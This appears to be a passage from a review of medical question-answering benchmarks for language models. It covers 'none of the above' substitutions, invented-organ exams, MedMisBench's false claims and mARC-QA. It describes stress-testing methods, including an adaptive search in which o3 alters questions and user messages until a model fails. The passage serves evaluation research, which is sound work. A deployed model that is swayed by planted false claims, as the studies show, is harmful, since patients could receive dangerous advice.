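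Little (2023), in *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?*, describes an earlier experiment in which people answered more trivia questions correctly with no options than with a list on which "none of the above" was right. Some of them must have known the answer, failed to find it on the list, and picked something else anyway. In Little's own experiments, "none of the above" did no measurable harm when it replaced a wrong option. But on one question from a psychology course, where it was the right answer and the alternatives were tempting, only 22% of one class and 7% of another chose it. The students were about as confident in their answers to that question as in their other answers. Little didn't test a version of the question with the right answer listed, so some of the difficulty may have come from the subject matter.

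Models show much the same pattern. Tam and colleagues tested 28 of them on suitable questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 57 subjects. Scores barely changed when "none of the above" replaced a wrong option, but fell by 30% to 50% when it replaced the right one. DeepSeek-V3 went from 90.8% to 65.7%. The drop was more than three times as large in business ethics as in mathematics. They suggest this is because a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem before looking at the options and then see that it isn't there, whereas in business ethics it has to compare the options with each other. Much of medicine is closer to business ethics in this respect.

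*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models often choose whichever option is least wrong, which would explain the failures. Candidates taking single-best-answer exams are told to do roughly the same thing, and developers have trained models on many exam questions.

The most useful evidence on whether the drop reflects habit or ignorance comes from a training experiment. Tam and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B, a small model, extra practice on questions that included "none of the above":

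| Version of the question | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| "None" is the right answer | 28.5% | 57.7% |
| "None" is a wrong option | 64.1% | 54.7% |

The ordinary score hardly moved, so the model doesn't seem to have learned many new facts. But its score on questions where "none" was right doubled, which suggests that a large part of the original deficit was a tendency to avoid that option. The last row shows that the model also chose "none" more often in general, including when that answer was wrong.

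The wording of the correct option also affects scores more than it should if the test measures knowledge. In another trial by Tam and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 32.3% when the correct option was "None of the above" and 13.4% when it was "Answer not found".

A model can even score higher after the substitution. MediPhi, a small medical model, rose from 33.5% to 61.0% on the Polish version of the final medical exam when "none" became the right answer, but scored only 20% on the English version. Lasik and colleagues attribute the rise to a bias towards "none". If "none" is always right, a model that chooses it every time gets full marks without reading the vignettes. All 68 of Bedi and colleagues' altered questions have this weakness, and adding questions where "none" is wrong would correct it.

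The drop in accuracy doesn't separate reasoning from pattern matching as cleanly as Bedi and colleagues suggest. The comparison between models is more reliable because all six answered the same 68 questions. Llama-3.3-70B depended heavily on seeing the right answer in the list, whether because of weak knowledge or habit, while DeepSeek-R1 mostly did not.

### Shuffling, splitting and removing the options

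Some format changes don't use "none of the above". The mildest is to reorder the options, which shouldn't affect the answer. Wen and colleagues did this to test for memorised answers. The large models they tested mostly kept the same answers, but the small ones often did not. The small models may have memorised the letter of the correct option rather than the diagnosis.

The researchers then padded each list to 26 options with answers taken from other MedQA questions. Large models without reasoning training became somewhat less consistent, and small models became much less consistent. But when the researchers presented an answer and asked whether it was true or false, the small models did better than they had with the shuffled lists. They apparently had much of the relevant knowledge but had used a shortcut instead in the familiar multiple-choice format.

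Some large models also had trouble with the true-or-false version. OpenAI's o1 was much less likely to accept the correct answer when the researchers hid the other options. This may not be a fault in the model, because a question such as "What is the most likely diagnosis?" calls for comparison, which is harder when the alternatives are hidden.

Lasik and colleagues changed the Polish exams in three further ways. Some of the original questions list numbered statements and offer combinations of them as options, such as "1 and 3" or "1, 2 and 4". The researchers removed the combinations and asked the model to name every true statement. Other questions have an option such as "C and D are correct". The researchers deleted that option and asked for all the correct answers. They also turned questions that made sense without any options into open questions.

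On the English version of the medical final, Qwen3.5-122B's score fell from 83.5% to 63.0% when it had to name the true statements, and from 82.1% to 51.2% when it had to find all the correct answers. Across all the exams, it averaged 47.0% over these two changes and the "none" substitution, compared with 77.3% on the same questions in their original form.

These drops show that the original format helped the model, but not that the model knew less medicine than its score implied, because the new tasks are harder for anyone. In the original format, a candidate who is sure that statement 2 is false can cross out every combination that contains it, and may be left with a single option. Without the listed combinations, five statements allow 31 possible answers, and one mistake loses the mark. A physician who was right about each statement 90% of the time, independently, would get all five right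 only 59% of the time.

Open questions are closest to how people use chatbots. Qwen3.5-122B answered 63% of these correctly, and no other model reached 53%. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked the answers, and its verdicts agreed substantially but far from perfectly with those of medical experts (a kappa of 0.65). A senior physician reviewed a sample of the disagreements and found that one recurring cause was answers that fitted a reasonable reading of the question but not the one the exam intended. Multiple-choice options help define the question, so removing them can make it ambiguous.

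In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, a study from Amazon, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the answer options from 512 MedQA cases and had nine openly available models write a diagnosis without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked the answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got 80.9% right, DeepSeek-R1 72.6% and Llama 3.1 8B 38.9%.

DeepSeek-R1 had scored 92.65% on Bedi and colleagues' 68 original questions, 20 points higher. Blind guessing among four options would account for about 7 of those points. Recognising the right answer in the list could account for much of the rest, but so could strict marking or a harder set of cases. Cai and colleagues didn't run the same cases with the options left in, so their experiment can't measure how much the options raised the score.

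To measure the effect of changing the text of the cases, the researchers used Claude to write ten irrelevant sentences about each patient's everyday life and scattered them through the vignette. A clinician reviewed a tenth of the cases and found nothing in the added sentences that should affect the diagnosis. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by 9.4 points. The scores of gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 fell by 1.5 and 2.1 points, both small enough to be due to chance. Replacing the added sentences with blank space did not lower the scores of the two weaker models tested this way, so the problem was the content of the sentences, not the extra length.

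In one case, a man's kidneys fail two weeks after doctors passed a catheter into his heart. The likely cause is cholesterol that broke loose from an artery wall during the procedure. One of the added sentences mentions his new granite countertops. Llama 3.1 8B's diagnosis was scleroderma renal crisis, a rare kidney disease, triggered by silica from the granite. gpt-oss-120b's output described the countertops as irrelevant and attributed the kidney failure to the cholesterol.

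Cai and colleagues also rewrote the cases to sound like a doctor talking, with hesitations and changed units. In a separate version, they replaced common words with abbreviations from clinical notes. Neither change noticeably affected DeepSeek-R1's performance, which should have dropped if the model had been relying on the exact wording of published exam questions.

### An exam about an organ that doesn't exist

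All of these experiments use real medical content and change the answer options or the exam format. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) instead wrote standard exam questions about invented medicine, so that no model could have learned any of the answers beforehand.

A physician made up an organ near the heart, the Glianorex, and wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then used the textbook to write four-option questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Together they wrote 488 questions in English and translated them into French. Two physicians rated the quality of a sample of 100 and gave almost full marks.

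The models averaged 64% without having seen the textbooks, although a score of about 25% would have been unsurprising. The two physicians, who had not seen the textbooks either, each scored 27% on the sample of 100 questions.

To find out where the extra marks came from, Griot and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 the options without the questions. It scored 46.5%, compared with 70.1% with both, so it could get almost half of its advantage over random guessing from the options alone. Its written reasoning shows some of its methods. It favoured highly specific answers when the others were generic, and it chose one option because it looked the most "constructed". It also applied facts about real autoimmune diseases to imaginary ones, and sometimes invented knowledge about the Glianorex.

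Some of this is reasonable inference, such as expecting a disease whose name ends in "-itis" to involve inflammation and preferring a treatment that reduces it. But the physicians could have used the same clue, and they still scored no better than chance.

Griot and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests may overestimate what models know about medicine. The size of the effect is less certain, because language models wrote the questions, and models may be good at spotting which of four options another model wrote as the correct answer. The researchers repeated the whole procedure with a second question writer, but that was also a language model. Questions written by an exam board might contain fewer such clues.

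Even if test-taking skill helped this much on real exams, its effect would depend on the score. Suppose it lets a model get 64% of the questions it can't answer from medical knowledge, instead of the 25% expected from random guessing. By the formula used earlier, a score of 75% would then mean that the model could answer 31% of the questions from medical knowledge, rather than 67%. For a score of 97%, the figure would be 92% rather than 96%. The Glianorex result is therefore a serious problem for middling scores, but only a small one for the scores that the leading models now get on MedQA.

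The Glianorex experiment also raises doubts about some specialised medical models. Griot and colleagues tested two versions of Mistral 7B, a small general model, that had further training on medical material. They had made one in earlier work, and another group had made the other using only multiple-choice questions. Both beat the original model on the English questions about the Glianorex, though neither could have learned anything about it. They had no such advantage in French. The extra training had therefore taught them, at least in part, how to take an English-language medical exam.

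### Reasoning models and the models of 2026

Reasoning models' scores drop less when the correct answer is missing from the options. In Bedi and colleagues' experiment, the two reasoning models lost 9 and 16 points, while the other four models lost between 26 and 38. Wen and colleagues compared three reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that reasoning training generally made answers more consistent. But it sometimes made them less consistent when the researchers hid the other options in the true-or-false test or mentioned "none of the above" only in the instructions.

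Newer models also seem to lose fewer points. When "none" replaced the right answer in the Polish exams, Llama-3.3-70B, from 2024, lost between 52 and 69 points, depending on the exam. Qwen3.5-122B, from 2026, lost between 29 and 38 under the same conditions. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-9B lost fewer points than the Llama model on every exam with about an eighth as many parameters. These drops are still large, but most models could answer only with a letter. Lasik and colleagues didn't test the flagship commercial models.

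In September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 questions based on MedQA. Each question has "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer" as extra options. "None of the above" is correct for 115 questions, and "I don't know" is correct for another 162, which are either malformed or about a fictional organ. Because both options are usually wrong, a model that always chose one of them would score poorly.

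GPT-6 Sol scored 82.7% with reasoning and 80.7% without. It chose "I don't know" for only 8.6% of the 162 unanswerable questions, and the other 148 accounted for most of its 237 errors. On the remaining 1,211 questions, including those where "None of the above" was right, it was correct about 93% of the time. Nearly 1,100 of these were ordinary questions, so the figure doesn't show how much accuracy fell when the correct answer was missing.

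Exam technique does not seem to explain GPT-6 Sol's failure to say "I don't know". A candidate who loses no marks for a wrong answer should always guess, but the researchers also asked the model how likely each option was to be correct, so it could have given a low probability if it was knowingly guessing. It gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 90% in 180 of its 237 errors. Only 89 of the 237 errors were on answerable questions, so at least 91 of these confident errors were on questions that had no answer.

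## Experiments that add misleading statements to a question

GPT-6 Sol's confident answers to unanswerable questions suggest that a model may not detect when something is wrong with a question. This matters because the text people paste into chatbots can include bad advice from websites and old mistakes from medical records. To study the problem, researchers add a false statement that supports a wrong option and leave the patient, the question and the options unchanged. They then look at the questions the model answered correctly without the statement. The model probably had the medical knowledge it needed for those, so new errors most likely come from the statement.

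### MedMisBench

In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues released MedMisBench, a set of 10,932 multiple-choice questions paired with false statements. The questions come from MedQA, MedXpertQA, Humanity's Last Exam, MedMCQA (Indian entrance-exam questions), and MedJourney (a Chinese set about the stages of a patient's care). For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a true sentence supporting the right answer and a false sentence supporting each wrong answer.

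Each false claim belongs to one of Zhou and colleagues' five content types, such as an altered threshold or an invented exception. It is presented as a plain statement of fact, as something the patient or family said, or as coming from an authority such as a guideline, a hospital protocol or a senior doctor. In one question, a father claims that the family doesn't need preventive antibiotics because the mother was recently vaccinated against whooping cough. In another, an invented protocol requires blood thinners and surgery to remove a clot for a patient whose only listed symptom is pain in the upper right abdomen after an operation.

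Zhou and colleagues tested seven models, four of them at two levels of reasoning effort, under two conditions. The question came with either a single false claim or the sentences for all the options, including the true one. In the table, "Lost" is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

| Model (reasoning effort) | Original accuracy | Accuracy, one false claim | Accuracy, claims for every option | Lost, one false claim | Lost, claims for every option |
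|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 83.5% | 29.9% | 82.1% | 65.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (low) | 83.1% | 32.6% | 83.3% | 61.7% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 81.3% | 53.0% | 85.0% | 36.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.4 (none) | 74.9% | 47.8% | 80.4% | 39.6% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (medium) | 77.6% | 37.2% | 70.4% | 54.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (minimal) | 71.0% | 47.4% | 69.4% | 37.5% | 18.9% |
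| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (medium) | 75.6% | 47.5% | 81.6% | 39.9% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (low) | 70.3% | 43.2% | 77.8% | 42.6% | 9.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.6% | 30.6% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 31.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.7% | 22.2% | 36.7% | 65.1% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0% | 27.1% | 49.5% | 65.1% | 41.1% |
| Mean | 71.1% | 38.0% | 70.5% | 51.5% | 18.7% |

A single false claim cut mean accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. When the question included a claim for every option, accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as on the original questions. But an approximate calculation from the table suggests that models lost about 12 points on questions they had first got right and gained about 11 on questions they had first got wrong, presumably because the true claim helped. Models therefore do much better when a true claim appears alongside the false ones, but this doesn't show that they are good at ignoring false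 claims.

Added sentences lower accuracy much more when they make a false claim than when they are irrelevant. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, ten irrelevant sentences lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy by only 1.5 points. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, which reuses 8,627 of the MedMisBench questions, reports that a false claim lowered the same model's accuracy from 66.4% to 42.4%.

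### Differences between models

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on the original questions, but it lost more of its correct answers when a single false claim was added. Gemini lost 65.0% at high reasoning effort, while GPT-5.4 lost 36.1% at medium effort.

More reasoning did not reliably help. It reduced the losses of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by about 3 points each, but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's by about 3. With more reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on the original questions rose by almost 7 points, but the share of correct answers it lost also rose, from 37.5% to 54.0%. Perhaps a model that reasons for longer makes more use of everything in the question, including the false claim, but the experiment can't confirm this.

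These figures also depend on how the researchers prompted the model. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, GPT-5.4 at medium effort lost 19.3% of its correct answers when given the same kind of claim, while Zhou and colleagues' results for the same three question sets imply a loss of about 37%. The two teams worded their prompts differently, and one of them told the model to think step by step and put the claim after the options. OpenAI may also have changed the model between the two experiments.

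### The apparent source of the claim

Models lost 69.5% of their correct answers when the misleading claim was attributed to an authority, 65.2% when it had no stated source, and 18.5% when it was attributed to the patient. On average, then, citing an authority made a claim only slightly more misleading than giving no source, while attributing it to the patient made it much less so. The gap between authorities and patients was largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort, which lost 94.1% of its correct answers with authorities and 13.9% with patients. GPT-5.4 at medium effort lost fewer correct answers when the claim was attributed to an authority (47.1%) than when it had no stated source (55.1%).

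Mahmud Omar and colleagues found something similar in an earlier study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They gave 20 models 3.4 million prompts containing invented medical information, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* reports that models were especially likely to accept false claims written in authoritative clinical prose, and less likely to accept them when they were presented with most kinds of logical fallacy.

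The type of false content also seems to matter. Models lost 64.1% of their correct answers when the added statement was an invented exception and 60.9% when it was an altered threshold, but only 20.9% when it was a striking but irrelevant detail. The last figure may be low largely because of who made the statements. Models tend to disbelieve patients, who were the source of 787 of the 952 irrelevant details among the 8,627 reused questions but only about a fifth of the invented exceptions.

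### Deference or ignorance

A model can fail a MedMisBench question because it lacks the knowledge to identify the added claim as false, or because it gives the claim more weight than its own medical knowledge, which is sometimes reasonable.

One of the false claims is that revised guidelines have shortened the minimum length of a manic episode from the usual week to five days. Psychiatrists do revise their criteria, and a model's training data would not include a revision made after it was trained. A doctor who met this claim in an exam, with no way to look it up, might well accept it. An invented hospital protocol is even harder to dispute, because nobody outside the hospital would expect to have read it. By contrast, one of the unattributed claims links segment VIII of the liver to the bile ducts on the left. It drains to the right, and this is anatomy, which a new guideline can't change.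 Zhou and colleagues don't separate claims that might conceivably be true from claims that couldn't be, so their averages combine cases where accepting the claim was justified with cases where it was plainly an error.

There is good evidence that deference accounts for much of the loss. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* describes a version of the test that replaced the false medical claim with a bare assertion such as "The correct answer is D," which contains no medical information that a model could wrongly believe. GPT-5.4 chose the false option 49% of the time after a bare assertion, 21% of the time after a false medical claim, and 5% of the time with neither. The source mattered here too. Compared with no assertion, GPT-5.4 chose the asserted option 71 points more often when the assertion was attributed to a guideline, but only 4 points more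 often when it was attributed to a patient.

Another way to tell deference from ignorance is to ask the model about the claim separately. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, did this with two models that had followed false statements in patient records. When asked to check the statement against the patient's findings, the same models rejected it in 84% to 89% of cases. Asking a model to check a statement hints that it might be wrong, so the models may have been more likely to reject these statements than they would be in normal use. Still, they evidently had the knowledge to object and had not used it.

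Letting a model search the web also helps. Zhou and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a web search tool for the 93 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Without the tool, it lost 22 of its 27 initially correct answers after a false claim was added. With the tool, it lost 5 of 31. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved less, losing 18 of 23 without the tool and 11 of 27 with it. Warning models that the added text might be false helped less than search did. On a sample of 600 questions, the warning reduced the losses of three models by 10 to 14 percentage points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still lost 48% of its correct answers.

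Deferring to an added statement can be reasonable in an exam but dangerous in a hospital. A doctor who reads a surprising guideline can look it up, ask a colleague or record a doubt, but MedMisBench accepts only a letter. A model that chose the targeted option while pointing out that the claim contradicted standard practice would get no credit. MedMisBench also shares a weakness with tests on which "none of the above" is always right, because false claims would not lower the score of a model that ignored every added statement. Such a model would be of little use in a hospital whose protocols differ from the textbook. A better test would mix false claims with genuine updates that change the right answer.

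### Whether the original answer was still right

These losses count as errors only if the original answer is still the best one after the claim is added. Zhou and colleagues asked a panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers from seven countries to check this. The panel reviewed 89 items and found that the original answer still held in 75 (84.3%) and that the added claim was clearly false in 65 (73.0%).

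Suppose, as a worst case, that models lost their answer on every item where it no longer held. The loss on the remaining items would then be

$$\frac{51.5-15.7}{84.3}\approx 42\%.$$

The same calculation for the items with no clear falsehood gives about 34%, so flawed items could account for a good part of the headline figure, but not most of it.

A model may also answer the same question differently by chance. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* measures this for a small, 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. When the model was asked again without a false claim, 20.5% of its initially correct answers became wrong, but only 5.2% moved to the option that the false claim would have supported. With the claim added, 69.4% moved to that option. The share of answers that move to the targeted option is therefore a more reliable measure of the claim's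 effect than the total loss of correct answers. In MedMisBench that share averaged 45.4%, not far below the total loss of 51.5%, and Zhou and colleagues used settings that reduce random variation.

The panel also rated how much harm could result from acting on 89 responses from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 34 (38.2%), the model gave the wrong answer, relied on the false claim and created a risk of serious harm. In another 41, the answer was wrong but the potential harm was low or moderate. These counts use the more serious rating where two reviewers disagreed. Counting only the responses that two reviewers independently placed in the worst category lowers the 38.2% to 20.2%.

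The 38.2% figure overstates the chance that a false claim produces dangerous advice, because the sample evidently contained too many wrong answers. At least 75 of the 89 responses (84%) were wrong, whereas the same three models got about 57% of the full set wrong when they saw one false claim. A little under half of the wrong answers were potentially serious, which would be about a quarter of all responses to a false claim if the 57% error rate applies. No doctors took the test, so it is unknown how many of them the same claims would have misled.

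### An adaptive search for failures

Zhou and colleagues fixed their false claims in advance, so every model received the same ones. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) instead had another model, OpenAI's o3, choose from six alterations to try to make each model fail. The paper's 2025 preprint includes the researchers' own ratings of how plausible each alteration is in real use.

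| Alteration | What changes | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | "None of the options are correct" replaces the right answer | Low |
| Question inversion | The question asks which options are not the best, and the model must name them all | Low |
| Choice expansion | Extra distractors bring the list to eight or nine options | Low |
| Narrative distraction | A sentence mentions something irrelevant, such as a cousin's lucky number | Medium |
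| Cognitive bait | Three sentences favour a wrong answer, for example by citing colleagues' opinions | High |
| Physiological impossibility | A measurement becomes impossible, such as a temperature of 48 °C, and the right answer becomes a new option that points this out | High |

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models released between 2024 and mid-2025. The models' median score on the ordinary MedQA questions was 86%. It fell to 80% when the researchers replaced the usual instruction that only one option is correct with a warning that several might be correct. They kept this warning for the rest of the experiment, which used 100 questions that each model had answered correctly. For each question, o3 picked one or more alterations, read the model's answer, and tried something else if the answer was still right. It stopped at the first wrong answer or after five rounds.

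The median model failed on 94% of the questions it had first answered correctly. The most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69%. The results hardly changed when Pan and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times for three of the models. OpenAI's o3, for example, averaged 77.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

### Worst-case and average failure

A stable result can still be a worst case. If a model has a probability $p$ of failing in any one round, and the rounds are independent, its probability of failing at least once in $k$ rounds is

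$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A 30% chance of failure per round becomes an 83% chance of at least one failure over five rounds. By the same calculation, the median of 94% corresponds to a failure rate of about 43% per round, and o4-mini's 69% to about 21%. A doctor who got one altered question in ten wrong would fail 41% of these five-round searches.

Real rounds aren't independent. If a model always failed on the same 30% of questions and never on the others, five rounds would find no more failures than one. But o3 could see which alterations had already failed and choose a better one, which should make later rounds more effective. The preprint also shows that repetition affects some models more than others. Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 often failed on the first attempt, so the number of rounds has little effect on their high failure rates. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 rarely failed on the first attempt, so the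 search makes the largest difference to the scores of the best models.

A worst-case figure is useful if someone may be trying to make the model fail, or if so many people will use it that unusual wordings are bound to appear. For a patient who asks one question, the average failure rate across the ways people actually write is more useful. Neither experiment measures that average. MedMisBench comes closer because it gives each model one attempt at a fixed question, but every question contains a false claim. If only one real question in twenty contained a false claim, and such claims made models lose half of their correct answers, models would lose about 2.5% of their correct answers overall.

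### What counts as a failure

Some of the failures that Pan and colleagues counted are also less serious than they sound. One question asks why a man who caught gonorrhoea twice gained no lasting immunity from the first infection. The answer is that the bacterium keeps changing the proteins on its surface. Claude Sonnet 4 answered four altered versions correctly. The fifth asked which explanations were *not* the best, and mentioned a cousin's puppy that needed a series of vaccinations. The model correctly left the right explanation off its list and named three of the four wrong ones, but the scoring rules treated the answer as a failure because it missed "lack of necessary vaccination". Inverting the question, as the fifth version did, had the highest average failure rate of any single alteration, at 60%, but it is one of the three alterations that the researchers considered least plausible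 in practice.

Physicians checked samples of the altered questions and found 96% of the inversions, 97% of the impossible values and 86% of the longer lists valid. Pan and colleagues treated the "none" substitutions as effectively always valid because a fixed rule produced them. That is hard to reconcile with Bedi and colleagues' experiment, in which a clinician approved only 68 of 100. Such flaws matter more in an adaptive search, which stops at the first answer that disagrees with the key. An invalid version therefore has a good chance of ending the search, much as questions with wrong keys survive a filter that keeps whatever models get wrong.

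It is less clear how much the misleading hints contributed on MedQA. Pan and colleagues call them highly effective in one part of the paper but ineffective in another, where they suggest that models have learned to ignore such hints in familiar exam language.

The second half of the experiment avoids several of these problems. Pan and colleagues took 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, in which graders mark responses against criteria written by physicians, and tested the six models that did best on them. Only distraction, bait and impossible values apply to questions without answer options, so this half omitted the three least plausible alterations. It also allowed only one attempt per case. o3 picked a criterion that the tested model's first response had met, rewrote the user's message to try to make the model miss it, and counted a failure if the new response missed it. All six models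 failed more than 70% of the time, averaging 76%. Physicians judged at least 92% of each type of rewritten message valid, and agreed with the automatic grader on 189 of 197 test items.

This result is stronger evidence of brittleness than the 94% on MedQA because repeated attempts can't explain it. But o3 still chose which criterion to target. Each case came with between 5 and 20 criteria before the physicians removed the subjective ones, and a response that misses one may meet all the others. Some responses would probably also have missed the chosen criterion after a harmless rewording. Pan and colleagues don't report a comparison with harmless rewordings, so the share of the 76% due to the misleading content is unknown.

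## Cases where the familiar pattern gives the wrong diagnosis

MedMisBench misleads models by adding false information to a question. A vignette can also mislead when every statement in it is true, as with the man who has all the signs of appendicitis but no appendix. To answer correctly, a model has to give one true detail more weight than several others.

### The Einstellung effect

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out water with three jars. In one problem, the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task was to get 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the smallest jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After several such problems, people got jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. Many used the long method again, although 23 − 3 is enough. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target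 of 25, the long method gives 42, and some of those who had practised it failed to find 28 − 3. People who had not practised it usually saw the short solution.

When a practised method blocks a better one, this is called the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. The last jar problem is the closest to a confounding case because the familiar method gives a wrong answer there, not just a slow one.

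The comparison with language models is loose. Luchins could compare people who had practised with people who hadn't, but a model's practice happens during training, and nobody has a copy of the same model that learned medicine without the common patterns. Researchers therefore have to infer the effect of learning those patterns from the model's mistakes.

### One hundred questions written to provoke it

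Kim and colleagues wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, called mARC-QA, to provoke the effect in models. Each question follows at least one of three design rules:

- A familiar cue appears alongside a fact that rules out the usual conclusion.
- The usual test or treatment is tempting, but the vignette doesn't justify it, and one of the options is to seek more information.
- A measurement is near or beyond a standard cutoff, but the context shows that the cutoff doesn't apply to this patient.

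The case of the lethargic patient without a brain follows the first rule. He has an invented condition, "Nobrain syndrome", that also left him without eyes or limbs, and he takes two drugs, one of which is warfarin. The options include a scan for a brain bleed, a scan for a stroke, and plasma with vitamin K to reverse the warfarin. GPT-4o chose the plasma and vitamin K, and mentioned a possible brain bleed in its explanation. The keyed answer is to obtain more history, since the lethargy may not be new. The question is a little unfair, because a man without a brain can't be lethargic in the usual sense, and a doctor might well be unsure what the question is testing.

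Another question concerns a man who has spent his whole life on a space station and normally has a blood pressure of about 90/60. He appears to be asleep, with a pulse of 40 and a pressure of 75/59. GPT-4o chose norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, but the keyed answer is to try to wake him up.

Kim and colleagues accept that doctors are unlikely to meet such patients. They wanted to find weaknesses in models, not to predict how well anyone would practise medicine. They included a question only if at least two of three physicians considered it reasonable for a new medical graduate, so that a lack of knowledge would not explain the errors.

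Five doctors (three internists, a paediatrician and a neurologist) took the test online with a two-hour limit and averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. The doctors' lead over each model was statistically significant. Three small or specialised medical models scored close to 0%, well below chance, because their responses went off topic, so their scores are not evidence that they fixate on familiar patterns.

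mARC-QA has no ordinary version of each question to compare with the altered one. When a model gets the space-station question wrong, it may have followed a habit, or the strange premise may have confused it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their expert review checked the content of the questions and did not establish that they measure the Einstellung effect.

### The questions that most doctors missed

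A third of the doctors' answers were marked wrong, which could mean that some of the answer keys are wrong. Kim and colleagues looked at the 20 questions that at least three of the five doctors had missed. They had already run each model 15 times on every question, changing the patient's age by a few days each time. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of the 20 (right in at least 11 of the 15 runs), consistently wrong on eight (right in at most four), and in between on three. Kim and colleagues argue that its answers would have varied more from run to run if the questions were ambiguous or had wrong keys.

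This is a reasonable argument against ambiguity, although a model can also settle on one reading of an ambiguous question and stick to it, particularly when so little changes between runs. It is a poor argument against wrong keys, because if the key lists B and the right answer is C, a good model will choose C every time and appear to be confidently wrong. Any wrong keys would probably be among the eight questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and most of the doctors missed. Kim and colleagues inspected those eight and found no systematic flaws. It would also help to know whether the doctors and the model chose the same option, because competent people who disagree with a wrong key tend to agree with each other.

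The doctors' own answers are more reassuring about the answer key. If a keyed answer were wrong, nearly all five doctors should have chosen a different one, but four or more did so on only three of the 20 questions. On the other 17, exactly two doctors chose the keyed answer.

In fact, these 20 questions may not be unusual at all. Suppose every question were equally hard, and each doctor had a 34% chance of missing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of the five would miss a given question is then

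$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.34)^k(0.66)^{5-k}\approx 0.22,$$

or about 22 questions in a set of 100. By the same calculation, four or more doctors would miss about five. The actual numbers were 20 and three. DeepSeek-R1 also found the 20 questions no harder than the rest, averaging 51% on them and 52% overall.

An answer key can be the best option listed and still be open to argument. One question that Kim and colleagues print in full describes a four-year-old boy who was born without a left arm and whose right arm was amputated below the elbow a month ago. After a car crash, he has two broken legs and a blood pressure of 55/30, which an experienced nurse measured on his right arm. o1 chose to recheck the pressure on his forehead, citing special cuffs that don't exist. The key is to start maintenance fluids, a slow drip that covers a child's normal daily needs. Kim and colleagues treat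 the reading as doubtful because of the amputation, but a cuff goes around the upper arm, which the boy still has. If the reading is correct, he is in shock and needs fluid much faster than a maintenance drip supplies it. None of the other four options is better, but a trauma doctor would probably not be satisfied with any of the five.

### Scores on mARC-QA since 2024

All of these models came out in 2024 or January 2025. A year later, much the same team tested newer ones. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 75% and the doctors 66%. That difference was not statistically significant, nor were those between the doctors and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 Fast. With only five doctors, the comparison could easily miss a real gap in either direction. Still, the best model no longer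 trails the doctors, as it did by 14 points in the earlier test.

Shidara and colleagues give Claude Opus 4.1's score a 95% confidence interval of 73.8% to 76.3%. The interval is narrow because it covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same 100 questions. On a new set of 100 questions written in the same way, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way.

Shidara and colleagues also returned to the 20 questions that most of the doctors had missed. Claude Opus 4.1 was consistently right on 55% of them, and the top five models on 55% to 70%. They suggest that these models may be less prone than people to the Einstellung effect. The comparison is unfair to the doctors, whose average of 36% is low because the set contains only questions that most of them missed. Based on the calculation above, a sixth doctor would probably score close to 66% on the same questions.

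Contamination could account for some of the improvement. The questions have been public since February 2025, and developers may have trained later models on them.

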